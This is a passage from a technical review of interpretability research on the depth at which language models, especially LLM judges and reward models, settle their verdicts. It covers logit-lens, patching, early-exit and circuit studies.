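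The experiment shows when the set of possible answers is fixed, not when the answer itself is. Gupta and colleagues counted either sentiment label as a switch, even if it wasn't the label the original sentence had received. The evidence for when the model chooses among the options is their ranking under the lens, averaged over many questions. This average could include some questions on which the model's choice was stable from the middle layers onwards.

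### How late the last change comes

A saturation event is the point after which the leading token no longer changes, the same point that the last-change rule identifies. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) studied these events in the 48-layer GPT2-XL, using 60,000 tokens of news text. In one passage, the model predicted "artist" at two positions, and the prediction became fixed at layer 25 in one and layer 40 in the other, so the depth depends on the context and not just on the word.

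Lioubashevski and colleagues also found that the top token in the final ranking tends to become fixed first, then the second, then the third. For a judge, this would mean that the margin between A and B can keep changing after the verdict is fixed. The same order appeared, more weakly, in a GPT2-XL with random weights, so it is partly a product of the architecture and doesn't show that the model finishes with one candidate before turning to the next. The study left out every token whose top prediction became fixed after 85 percent of the layers, because the analysis needed some layers after that point. It therefore can't show how common very late settling is.

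*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) applied the last-change rule with a plain logit lens to text that six open models wrote in response to nine prompts. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33 percent in Llama-3.1-8B to 85 percent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models. In gpt-oss-20B, the median settling depth was 0.87, or about the 21st of 24 layers. In most of the models, a few tokens settled much earlier than the rest.

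Llama-3.1-8B was the only base model in the set, with no further training to follow instructions or reason. Its lower share might reflect that, but it also wrote very repetitive text, using only 45 different tokens in one run of 2,048. The next token is easy to predict when a model repeats itself, and easy tokens tend to settle early. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-20B also repeated itself heavily on at least one prompt. Hu always took the most probable token and gave the models raw text without their usual chat format. Both choices make repetition more likely, so the exact percentages could change under normal use.

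The prediction also narrows before it settles. Hu measured the spread of each layer's probabilities and found that they became concentrated on fewer tokens in the middle layers, before the leading token stopped changing. This fits the two phases that Gupta and colleagues found in multiple-choice tasks, where the model first narrows the options to a short list and later settles on one.

The depth at which a model's predictions appear to settle depends on the measure. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used three measures on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, working on school mathematics problems, layers switched from mostly cancelling what is in the residual stream to mostly reinforcing it at a depth of 0.75. The KL divergence between the logit lens reading and the final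 output fell below half of its maximum at 0.93. Even a modest overlap of more than 30 percent between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five came only at 0.96.

### Do harder problems settle later?

Gupta and colleagues lean towards the view that hard judgments settle later than easy ones. They describe depth use as "complexity-driven" because content words appear in later layers than function words. Two other studies seem to contradict them.

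Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later tokens, but it affected the current token as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and does not compute results for later use. They also found that the layers that mattered most were at about the same depth for mathematics problems of different difficulty and for questions that need different numbers of reasoning steps.

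Hu and colleagues got a similar result across three benchmarks, from everyday sentence completion to competition mathematics. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the measure based on KL divergence was 0.93 on all three. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more of their depth than the models they came from. The KL measure is sometimes unstable. For one small model, it was 0.07 on school mathematics and 0.89 on competition mathematics. Overall, though, the results don't suggest that harder problems take more layers.

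These findings can all be true, because they compare different things. Gupta and colleagues compared tokens, whereas the other two studies compared problems. The solution to a competition problem contains many easy tokens, such as "the" and the second half of a long word, and an average over all of them may hide a few that settle late. Csordás and colleagues also measured how much a layer affects later tokens, rather than when the current token becomes fixed. A judge's whole comparison depends on a single token, the verdict, and only measurements on judges can show whether that token settles later for hard pairs.

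### How many layers can a model skip?

If a token is fixed at layer 20, the remaining layers don't affect which token the model chooses. Early exit is meant to save computation by skipping those layers. But the decision to stop has to be made before the final answer is computed, so it requires some sign that the current prediction won't change.

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, used confidence as the sign that a prediction had become fixed. Their method, CALM, stops at the first layer where a confidence score passes a threshold. They tried three scores: the gap between the two most probable tokens, the similarity between a layer's vector and the previous layer's, and the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether stopping is safe. The method made text generation up to three times faster while keeping the loss of quality within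 a chosen limit.

An ideal version that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's needed an average of only 1.53 of 8 layers per token, and its summaries scored almost the same as the full model's. That average is a depth of about 0.2, but it is a misleading guide to ordinary judges because the model had two features they lack. It was a T5, in which a separate stack of layers processes the whole input before the eight counted layers begin, and its training rewarded each of those eight layers for predicting the next token.

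Many later methods use the early answer only as a draft. *River-LLM* (2026) describes two of them, *LayerSkip* and *SpecEE*, which combine early exit with speculative decoding. A faster pass proposes tokens and the full model checks them, so a wrong early guess slows generation but doesn't reach the user.

Stopping early without such a check has become harder. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let models exit at a layer when its scores for all tokens were similar enough to the final scores. Those final scores are not available in normal use, so this rule should perform better than any practical rule of the same kind. They looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers without losing more than about 5 points of accuracy. The table gives their results for MMLU, a set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school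 mathematics problems.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, full and early | MMLU layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full and early | GSM8K layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41%, 38% | 4.69% | 21%, 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 54%, 52% | 0.18% | 37%, 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 76%, 73% | 0.32% | 85%, 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24%, 24% | 0% | 53%, 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41%, 39% | 0.10% | 54%, 51% | 0.62% |
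| gpt-oss-20B | 74%, 69% | 7.26% | 61%, 57% | 4.48% |

In Llama2-7B, 4.69 percent is about one and a half of the 32 layers. In most of the newer models, the figure is close to zero. Wei and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models' scores come to resemble their final scores at later layers, and that larger models usually leave more room for early exit than small ones.

gpt-oss-20B has the most room in this table, even though Hu found that its predictions settled the latest. This is probably because the two studies measured different parts of the output. Wei and colleagues compared the scores of all tokens, of which gpt-oss-20B has about 200,000. Those scores can look much the same from layer to layer while the top few tokens keep changing places, as Wei and colleagues observed in this model. Hu's rule depends only on the top-ranked token. Hu's measure is more relevant to a judge,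 whose verdict depends on which of two letters scores higher.

A layer can also be unnecessary even if the answer can't be read from it. Csordás and colleagues cite an experiment by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, although performance on mathematics fell. In the early-exit results, far fewer layers could be skipped. This may be because early exit always removes the last layers, which put the answer into a form that the output step can use, while pruning can keep them. Some of a judge's layers could therefore contribute little to its verdict even if no lens can read the verdict before the end.

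### When later layers overturn a correct answer

Later layers can also make an answer worse, which researchers who study early exit call overthinking. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses the word in a newer sense, for written reasoning that continues after the model has reached a correct answer, but in this report it refers only to layers.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) produced the effect by giving models misleading examples. A prompt might contain forty sentences with consistently wrong labels, followed by a new sentence to classify. In the early layers, the lens readings were about as accurate as with correct examples. Starting at a middle layer that was nearly the same for every dataset within a model, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones.

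When the examples in its prompt had wrong labels, the full GPT-J model was right 37 percent of the time on average over 14 datasets. Removing everything after layer 16 of 28 raised its accuracy to 48 percent. With correct labels, the same change lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points. Removing just the late attention heads worked as well as removing the late layers, while removing the late MLPs made almost no difference. The heads responsible were copying labels from the examples in the prompt. Removing late layers raised accuracy much less in two other models, by 3 points in GPT2-XL and 1 point in GPT-NeoX.

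Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, report a late failure that occurs even without misleading examples. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word, with 1, 2 and 3 as equally common answers. Most models did little better than guessing. Yet at most layers, probes trained on the vector at the end of the word recovered the right count more than 80 percent of the time, even when the model answered wrongly. The probes did worse at the position just before the answer.

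They then used the logit lens on about a hundred wrong answers to track the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. Most of the gap opened in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answered "1", the last layer's attention added about 9 percentage points to the gap and its MLP another 8. In LLaMA3.2-3B, the last MLP alone added about 7.5 points. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones showed much the same pattern.

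Datta and colleagues conclude that late components suppress a correct answer. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they included only cases in which the final answer was wrong. In those cases the wrong answer must end up ahead, and if both answers have tiny probabilities until the last layers, the gap can only open there, even if the correct answer never led. A patching result supports their conclusion more directly, because restoring one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B's last layer to its state on the original prompt made the correct answer less likely. So some suppression does occur, but the probes show only that the correct count was available in the vectors, not that the model had settled on it and then switched to another answer.

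A model can also suppress a word in its late layers because it was instructed to. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tracks the probability of a target word through a 28-layer model, with and without an instruction to avoid that word. The probability stayed near zero until about layer 21. When the model obeyed the instruction, the probability rose until around layer 25 and then fell. When it failed, the probability kept rising. Taking the model's answer at layer 25 would therefore have produced the forbidden word more often than waiting for the final layer.

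Some late changes don't alter the answer. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) compared predictions before and after GPT-2 Small's last MLP. On the tokens that a set of seven neurons marked as most predictable, the MLP lowered the probability of the correct token by 0.02 on average, but it moved that token into first place more than twice as often as it moved it out. So a drop in confidence near the end isn't a sign that the model has moved to a worse answer.

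### What to expect of a judge

A pairwise judge chooses between two letters named in the prompt, so its verdict should resemble the multiple-choice case. In a judge with 40 layers, "A" and "B" should reach the top ranks by about layer 20, and their order should become stable some time after that. Most judges are instruction-tuned models, which suggests that the verdict becomes fixed late, perhaps after layer 30 under the logit lens. A patch may succeed at an earlier layer, since it doesn't require the verdict to be in a form that the output step can read.

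The verdict could become fixed at an earlier layer in two cases. If a written explanation already names the better answer, the letter is as predictable as the last word of "New York City". Some comparisons may also be easy enough to decide as soon as the letters are in place. The results for whole problems don't rule out such differences at a single token.

A verdict can also appear to settle earlier than it does. Pythia leaned towards A in its middle layers across many different questions, so the lean can't have come from the content of each one. A similar lean in a judge would distort settling depths in the same way as a lens biased towards A.

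## At what layer does a judge's verdict form?

Mukherjee and Sitaram found that in pairwise judges, patching starts to flip the verdict a little past the middle of the network, but the logit lens usually can't read the verdict until about nine tenths of the way through. Studies of judges that rate one answer at a time, using different measures and models, have found depths of eight tenths or more.

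### Pairwise verdicts

Mukherjee and Sitaram assembled 50 judges from 21 model families and patched the 41 whose layers they could access within their memory limits. In the 39 judges with both measurements, the median causal decision depth was 0.58 and the median lens decoding depth was 0.91. In a judge with 40 layers, these correspond to about layers 23 and 36.

In 34 of the 39 judges, the patch worked at a shallower layer than where the lens first showed the final verdict, so a few unusual judges can't explain the gap. In the cube example, copying in the layer 23 vector from the run with swapped answers would change the verdict from A to B, 13 layers before the lens would show the judge's choice.

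The 0.58 figure is approximate. With only ten tested depths, a judge in which patching starts to work at 0.51 might be recorded as 0.6. The small number of pairs can also make the recorded onset too shallow. A patch that flips 40 percent of verdicts in the long run will flip five or more of eight pairs about one time in six, and its depth then counts as the onset under the rule. Mukherjee and Sitaram got stable results with three random seeds, so the median is probably not far off, but it can't distinguish layer 21 from layer 25 in a 40-layer judge.

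The lens figure of 0.91 is surprisingly high for a first-match rule, which easily produces chance matches at early layers. The researchers may therefore have compared the lens with the final verdicts over a whole set of pairs rather than one pair at a time, though their definition allows either. If they did, 0.91 is the depth at which the lens starts to match a judge's verdicts across the set, and some individual verdicts may be readable earlier.

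Steering, a different intervention, suggests that the verdict forms gradually. Researchers add a chosen direction to the residual stream and measure how far the verdict moves. At the same steering strength, the effect was 0.13 at a depth of 0.2, 0.47 at 0.5 and 1.70 at 0.9. Some increase is expected, since a change made near the end leaves fewer layers to counteract it. The three values give no sign that the verdict forms at a single layer, but three depths are too few to rule that out.

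### Easy pairs and misleading pairs

Mukherjee and Sitaram also compared lens readings on easy pairs with readings on misleading pairs, where the worse answer looks better. On easy pairs, the verdict appeared at the same depth with the logit lens as with the tuned lens. The logit lens was wrong at every depth on misleading pairs, and only a probe trained on human labels identified the better answer.

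"Wrong" here has to mean that the reading disagreed with the human label, since at the last layer the lens always matches the judge's verdict. The judges were usually wrong on these pairs, and they were also wrong at earlier layers. Averaging the readings of all layers gave an accuracy of 46 percent, the same as the final verdict. In the experiments by Halawi and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-J became more accurate when they removed its late layers. Judges misled by a polished answer don't seem to work like that, because the lens never shows them favouring the better answer at one layer and then switching at a later one.

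A reading can be wrong from the start and never change, so this comparison doesn't show that misleading pairs settle later than easy ones. A judge biased towards longer answers might favour B in the cube example from the first layer at which the lens works. To find out whether misleading pairs do settle later, researchers would need each pair's settling depth and verdict margin.

### How an error in a summary reaches the rating

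The pairwise results show where a verdict begins to form but little about how it develops. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang followed a single error through the layers of two judges that rate news summaries from 1 to 5. The judges were Themis, fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B, and Prometheus, fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. Both have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31 in the study.

Vasava and Jiang started with good summaries and had GPT-4o insert exactly one error into each, recording which words it changed. They used eight types of error:

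- Four make the summary harder to read: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling, and words or clauses in the wrong order.
- Four make it less faithful to the article: a swapped name, a changed number or date, a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or thing, and a statement turned into its opposite.

They then restored the clean output of one MLP or attention block at a time and measured the normalised causal effect, the share of the change in the judge's behaviour X that the restoration undoes. For restorations around the altered words, X is the expected rating:

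E = Σ r · P(r)

The sum runs over the ratings r from 1 to 5, and P(r) is the probability of rating r. A judge that gives 3 and 4 each a probability of 0.5 has an expected rating of 3.5, so X can reflect a shift too small to change the rating itself. For restorations at the decision position, X is the difference in score between the clean run's rating token and the damaged run's.

In both judges, the error first matters at the altered words. For every type of error, restoring an MLP's output there had the largest effect in layers 0 to 5. The effects of restoring attention depended more on the type of error. They spread over the next two or three tokens in layers 0 to 10 when a preposition was wrong, but stayed on the altered word, in the middle layers, when a name or number was swapped. Vasava and Jiang think the judge checks a preposition against the neighbouring words and a name against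 the article. This is plausible, but the patches show only where a restored output matters, not what the judge compares the altered word with.

The researchers next switched off Themis's 1,024 attention heads, the parallel parts of each attention block, one at a time. Layers 10 and 11 contained 30 percent of the heads whose removal clearly changed the result, almost five times as many as an even spread across layers would give. Some of these heads pushed towards the damaged summary's rating and others towards the clean one's. In Prometheus, the heads that mattered were spread over layers 10 to 15.

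In layers 13 to 15 of Themis, attention carries the result to the decision position. From there on, MLPs produce most of the effect. Restoring one MLP's output at the decision position recovered, on average, about 1 percent of the clean behaviour in layers before 15 and about 15 percent from layer 15 on. Recovery was largest in layers 17 to 18, 25 to 27 and especially 31, the last layer. In the lens readings, the rating appears at layer 26.

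Prometheus follows the same order, though less neatly in its last layers. Attention was still bringing information to the decision position in layers 29 and 30, and restoring the last MLP's clean output moved the judge away from the clean rating. The last MLP in Prometheus therefore partly counteracts the rating, whereas in Themis it strengthens it.

Repeating the experiment with summaries from XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, gave much the same results. In each judge, the rating became readable at the same layer as before, although attention in Prometheus now peaked at layer 16.

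These findings apply only to errors that the judges noticed. Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs in which the error changed the rating, and required the expected rating to move by at least 0.05 because the causal effect is unreliable for smaller changes. Only 25 to 40 percent of the pairs with readability errors and 50 to 70 percent of those with factual errors met these criteria. The study therefore leaves out the summaries in which a judge overlooked the error, which would be the most informative about careless judging. It also covers only one error per summary and only ratings given without an explanation.

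### What becomes readable at layer 26?

To locate where the rating forms, Vasava and Jiang applied the logit lens at the decision position and found the layer where the probability of the rating tokens rises most steeply. This was layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. Layers are numbered from 0, so these are the 27th and 26th of 32, at depths of 0.84 and 0.81.

The layer was the same for all eight types of error, and resampling the data didn't change it. If the judge chose its rating at that layer, we would expect the layer to vary, because a misspelling and a swapped name probably don't need the same amount of processing, and some summaries must be harder to rate than others. But every prompt asks for a digit from 1 to 5, whatever the summary contains. In Themis, the five digits together had almost no probability until about layer 22. The steep rise therefore probably shows when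 digits become the leading candidates, which is the narrowing that Gupta and colleagues found in multiple-choice tasks. The judge may choose among the digits at another layer.

The later readings in Prometheus support this interpretation. The probability of the rating it eventually gave a damaged summary peaked at about 0.5 near layer 30 and then fell, and a preference for 5, visible before layer 25, never fully disappeared. In Themis, the corresponding probability climbed towards 1.

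After the digits appear, the rating does depend on the type of error. Themis gave a 2 to summaries with swapped names or reversed statements, a 4 to those with a wrong tense, and a 3 to the rest. Prometheus gave swapped names and reversed statements a 1 and most other errors a 4. Researchers could find the layer where a judge settles on a rating by comparing only the five digits at each layer and noting where the most probable digit last changes.

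### What judge fine-tuning changes

Themis was fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B, so Vasava and Jiang ran the untuned Llama-3-8B on the same task to test which parts of the process come from training the model to judge. Attention carried the error to the decision position at about the same layer as in Themis, so this route existed before fine-tuning. The rating became readable at layer 28 (a depth of 0.91), two layers later than in Themis.

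The MLPs before layer 15 also differed between the two models. At the decision position, restoring one of them recovered about 6 percent of the clean behaviour in the untuned model and 1 percent in Themis. Fine-tuning seems to have removed the early layers' direct influence on the rating. The later MLPs changed less. Vasava and Jiang report almost equal averages, 0.131 in the untuned model and 0.125 in Themis, but the Themis figure matches their result for swapped names alone. Across all eight error types, Themis averaged 0.151, so the later MLPs may have become slightly more influential.

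The two-layer shift may come more from learning to answer with a digit than from learning to judge. Themis learned from many examples that a rating follows this kind of prompt, whereas the untuned model has to infer it from the instructions. This difference alone could make the digits emerge at an earlier layer. Testing a model fine-tuned to answer with a digit in an unrelated task would help check this explanation. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning has the opposite effect on the full set of token scores, which come to resemble the final scores at a later layer. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always make a model's output settle earlier. The study didn't test the untuned Mistral-7B, so it has no tuned-versus-untuned comparison for Prometheus.

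### One answer or two

Mukherjee and Sitaram report that, of the formats they tried, the decision forms latest when a judge scores a single answer against a rubric. On BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark for rubric scoring, it forms at a depth of 0.9 to 1.0.

The gap between 0.9–1.0 for rating and 0.58 for comparing may not mean that rating takes far more layers, because the two figures were measured differently. The patch behind the pairwise figure came from a run with the two answers swapped. A single answer can't be swapped, so the rubric figure must rest on a different patch or a different kind of reading. If it comes from a lens, it should be compared with the pairwise lens depth of 0.91, and the difference between the formats almost disappears. The two tasks also differ in the number of possible verdicts and in the texts themselves.

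A cleaner comparison comes from search engines, where language models judge whether a document answers a query. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B a pointwise question (does the document answer the query?) and a pairwise one (is the first document more relevant than the second?). The model had to reply "yes" or "no" to both, so the formats differed in the number of documents but not in the possible answers.

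They used 100 queries, each with a relevant and an irrelevant document. In the pointwise format, they patched activations from a run with the relevant document into a run with the irrelevant one. In the pairwise format, the two runs had the documents in opposite orders. In both formats, restoring attention at the last position had its largest effect at layer 15 of 32, and the early MLPs had their largest effect at the document tokens. Ranking the layers by the effect of their MLPs at the last position also gave very similar results in the two formats. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same broad progression from the documents to the last position.

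The layers Liu and colleagues identified are necessary for the judgments. They replaced the outputs of up to 80 of the 1,024 attention heads, choosing the most influential, with their average values. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.91 to 0.47 for pointwise judgments and from 0.86 to 0.50 for pairwise ones; guessing would score 0.5. Doing the same to 80 random heads had almost no effect.

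In a pilot experiment, they asked for "document A" or "document B" instead of "yes" or "no". The early layers gave much the same results as before, but the later layers differed considerably at the last position. The form of the answer therefore seems to matter more than the number of documents, mainly in the later layers. This fits the account by Feldhus and colleagues, in which a shared evaluator in the middle and late layers feeds a separate branch for each output format. That account would also explain why a lens, which depends on the answer tokens, can give different depths for two formats that share most of their processing.

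### Reward models

A reward model is a language model whose final output step gives a single number, the reward, in place of scores for every token. Developers use it to train other models towards answers that people prefer. It reads each answer in a separate run, and the answer with the higher reward wins. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapted the logit lens to such models by applying the reward step to the residual stream at each layer:

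r(ℓ) = w · h(ℓ) + b

Here w is the weight vector that turns the final vector into a reward, and b is a constant. The preference gap at a layer is the reading for the preferred answer minus the reading for the rejected one. Nadaf defined the settling depth as the first layer where this gap reaches half its final value.

On RewardBench pairs, Skywork, a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, reached that point at an average depth of 0.90 to 0.93, depending on the category, with little spread. ArmoRM, which also has 32 layers, averaged 0.64 to 0.78, and its depths varied widely from pair to pair.

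Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's design, which scores 19 separate objectives and weights them according to the prompt. The lens is also less reliable for this model because it uses the plain average of the 19 directions, not the combination the model applies to a given prompt. Correctness, the category with the smallest final gap, also had the lowest average depth and the largest spread. If a gap ends near zero, small fluctuations can carry it past the halfway mark at almost any layer, so some of ArmoRM's early settling may be noise.

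When Nadaf measured each component's direct contribution to the reward on one Skywork pair, the last three MLPs contributed most. Patching, which swaps activations between the two answers, instead had its largest effects in layers 0 and 1. But Nadaf swapped activations at every position in the text, and replacing layer 0's output everywhere is close to replacing the answer itself, so a large effect there is only weak evidence of when a preference forms. Nadaf ran the patching test on only one pair per category.

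Mukherjee and Sitaram found a similar mismatch in their judges. Direct contributions were largest at layer 30, but removing components had the largest effect at layer 18. A component in a middle layer can affect the verdict mostly by changing what later layers compute, and its direct contribution doesn't include that effect.

### Larger judges

Most of these measurements come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters or pool judges of many sizes. Mukherjee and Sitaram's five models with 70 billion parameters or more were too large to patch. Nadaf expects preferences to form later in larger reward models but has not tested this.

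The closest evidence on somewhat larger judges concerns the quality of the text, not the judge's verdict. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B rate 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They decomposed the vector at the decision position with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They then counted the features that were active disproportionately often on summaries experts had rated well, or on summaries experts had rated badly.

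Gemma, which has 62 layers, had 0 such features for coherence at layer 16, 3 at layer 31, 64 at layer 40 and 74 at layer 53. Most of the increase came between layers 31 and 40, at depths of about 0.5 to 0.65. Haldar and colleagues examined only these four layers, so they can't say where in that range it happened. The pattern in Qwen was uneven, with more of these features than Gemma at layer 16 and a dip at layer 40.

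Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, trained a probe at every layer of six smaller models (4 to 9 billion parameters) to predict human labels of whether a passage was relevant to a query. The probes did worst in the early layers, and for most queries the best layer was in the second half of the network.

Both studies locate information about the right answer, and the judge's own verdict may settle at a different depth.

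### Why the depths differ

The table gives the settling depths and the depth at which attention has its largest effect at the decision position. Where a study numbers its layers from 0, the depth is the layer number plus one, divided by 32.

| Study | Model | Format | What happens at this depth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | 39 open judges | Two answers | A patch flips most verdicts | 0.58 |
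| Mukherjee and Sitaram | 39 open judges | Two answers | The lens first matches the verdict | 0.91 |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | Open judges | One answer, rubric | The decision forms | 0.9–1.0 |
| *Beyond Scores* | Themis | One summary | Attention brings in the error | 0.44–0.50 |
| *Beyond Scores* | Themis | One summary | Rating digits become readable | 0.84 |
| *Beyond Scores* | Prometheus | One summary | Rating digits become readable | 0.81 |
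| *Beyond Scores* | Llama-3-8B, untuned | One summary | Rating digits become readable | 0.91 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | One or two documents | Attention has its largest effect | 0.50 |
| Nadaf | Skywork | One answer per run | Half the final preference gap | 0.90–0.93 |
| Nadaf | ArmoRM | One answer per run | Half the final preference gap | 0.64–0.78 |

The figures of 0.58 and 0.91 are compatible because later layers can use information that the lens can't yet decode. In the studies of Llama models, attention delivers the information to the decision position at a depth of about 0.5. Before that, patching this position transfers little, so an onset at 0.58 is roughly as expected. MLPs then process the information for roughly ten more layers before the answer tokens become readable.

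This sequence combines results from different models and tasks, and nobody has yet measured all its steps in one judge. It is also unclear how much the MLPs between the two depths contribute. They might only convert a finished decision into a letter or digit, or they might help form the decision from the information that attention has brought in.

A statement that a verdict forms at a certain depth therefore means little without the measure, the format and the model. The choice of figures can even change whether rating seems to settle later or earlier than pairwise comparison. Themis's ratings become readable at a depth of 0.84, which is later than the pairwise patching depth of 0.58 but earlier than the pairwise lens depth of 0.91.

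## What do the last layers do to the judgment?

The last layers help turn a judge's evaluation into the token that the prompt asks for, and the same evaluation may produce contradictory verdicts in different formats. A judge's activations often contain more information about quality than its verdict does. But most of the evidence for this comes from probes trained on labels that the judge never received, so it doesn't establish that the middle layers reach a good judgment and the last layers spoil it.

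### One comparison, two answers

Gemma-3-12B rated the two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The model may compare the descriptions differently in the two formats, or it may compare them the same way and then treat the result differently.

An invented example shows how the second could happen. Suppose the model's internal measure of similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.45 for this pair, and the two formats differ only in how the last step turns that value into an answer. If the rating format divides the range into five equal parts, the answer is a 3, and if the other format requires more than 0.5 for a "Yes", the answer is a "No".

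Feldhus and colleagues looked for such a shared comparison in five models: Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion, and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model the same items in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a choice between labels such as "Yes" and "No". The items came from five datasets:

- CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical.
- MultiNLI asks whether one statement follows from another.
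- STS-B asks how similar two sentences are.
- Yelp asks how positive a customer review is.
- RewardBench asks how helpful a response is.

Only RewardBench resembles the usual work of an LLM judge, and the models rated its responses one at a time, so the results concern pointwise judging.

### Tracing the judgment

The researchers searched each model for the connections that carry a judgment from one component, an attention head or an MLP, to a later one. They paired items with opposite labels and equal numbers of tokens, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and ran the model on both. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task, too many to test one by one, so they estimated the importance of each:

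score = (s_clean − s_corrupt) · ∇r

Here s is the sending component's output on each of the two items, and ∇r is the gradient of the expected rating at the receiving component, or how strongly the rating responds to a small change there. A connection scores high if the sender's output differs between the two items and the rating is sensitive to that difference. For connections between token positions, the score is also multiplied by the attention weight between those positions.

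Keeping the highest-scoring connections gives one circuit for the rating format and another for the label format. Feldhus and colleagues call the part that the two circuits share the latent evaluator, and the parts unique to each circuit task formatters. They define both terms by overlap, so it takes separate evidence to show that the shared part does the judging, as the name "evaluator" implies.

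They first tested whether the rating circuit is enough to produce the rating. While running the model on one item of a pair, they set the top connections to their values from the other item's run and measured how much of the difference in expected rating this recovered.

In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 connections recovered nearly the whole difference, while randomly chosen connections recovered almost none of it. Gemma-3-27B needed five connections on RewardBench. The four exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on RewardBench and Yelp, where recovery stayed near zero, and Llama-3.1-8B on MultiNLI and Yelp. The test supports the rating circuit as a whole, including its formatter, so it doesn't yet show what the shared part contributes.

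### Does the shared part do the judging?

If the shared components are specialised for judging, removing them should ruin judgments but leave other abilities mostly intact. Feldhus and colleagues removed these components by setting their output to zero, then tested the models on factual questions. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLPs from the rest of the model, and did this three times. The table gives accuracy on MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, where guessing would score 25 percent.

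| Model | Components removed | Intact model | Shared part removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLPs | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In every model except Gemma-3-12B, removing the shared part did about as much damage as removing random components, or less. The same was true on the other tests that asked the models to answer questions or check claims. But when the models had to complete factual sentences, removing the shared part did more damage than removing random components in both Gemma models. In Gemma-3-27B, accuracy fell from 59 to 46 percent, while the random removals did no harm. By contrast, disrupting the shared connections made ratings collapse on every task the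 researchers tried. They conclude that the shared part is specialised for judging in four of the five models.

In Gemma-3-12B, judging seems hard to separate from knowledge. Removing the three shared attention heads lowered accuracy on the clinical questions from 79 to 63 percent, while removing three random heads had no effect. Removing the shared heads made no difference when the model only had to complete a factual sentence, with no candidate answers to choose from. The heads may therefore help the model check answers, which is a kind of judging.

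The case for specialisation is weaker than the contrast suggests. Removing the shared part lowered the two smallest models' accuracy on the clinical questions by about 30 percentage points, so that part is clearly used for more than judging. The random control is also unstable. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy after removing two random MLPs had a standard deviation of 31 points across the three trials, so the result depends heavily on which MLPs were drawn. To disrupt the judgments, the researchers replaced the connections' values with those from the paired item, which had the opposite label, whereas in the factual tests they set whole components to zero. Swapping in those values should shift the rating even if the components also serve many other purposes.

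### Moving a judgment between formats

A more direct test moves the shared part's activations from one format to the other. Feldhus and colleagues recorded these activations while a model gave an item a high rating, then copied them into a run where it would otherwise have answered "No". If the shared part carries the judgment in a form that works in both formats, the answer should change to "Yes".

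In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer changed the answer on at least 99 percent of pairs in four of the five tasks and on 66 percent in the fifth. The model never output a "5", so the label format converted the copied judgment into a label. This is strong evidence that the two formats share an evaluation in that model. The transfer changed more than half of the answers in only seven of the 24 combinations of model and task, and five of those seven were Qwen2.5-7B's. In Gemma-3-27B, it changed 97 percent of answers on sentence similarity but at most about 5 percent on the other tasks.

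Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the formatters. For example, MultiNLI has three labels, so the copied signal may spread over them without raising any one above the others. They acknowledge that the failures could also occur because the shared components behave differently in the two formats.

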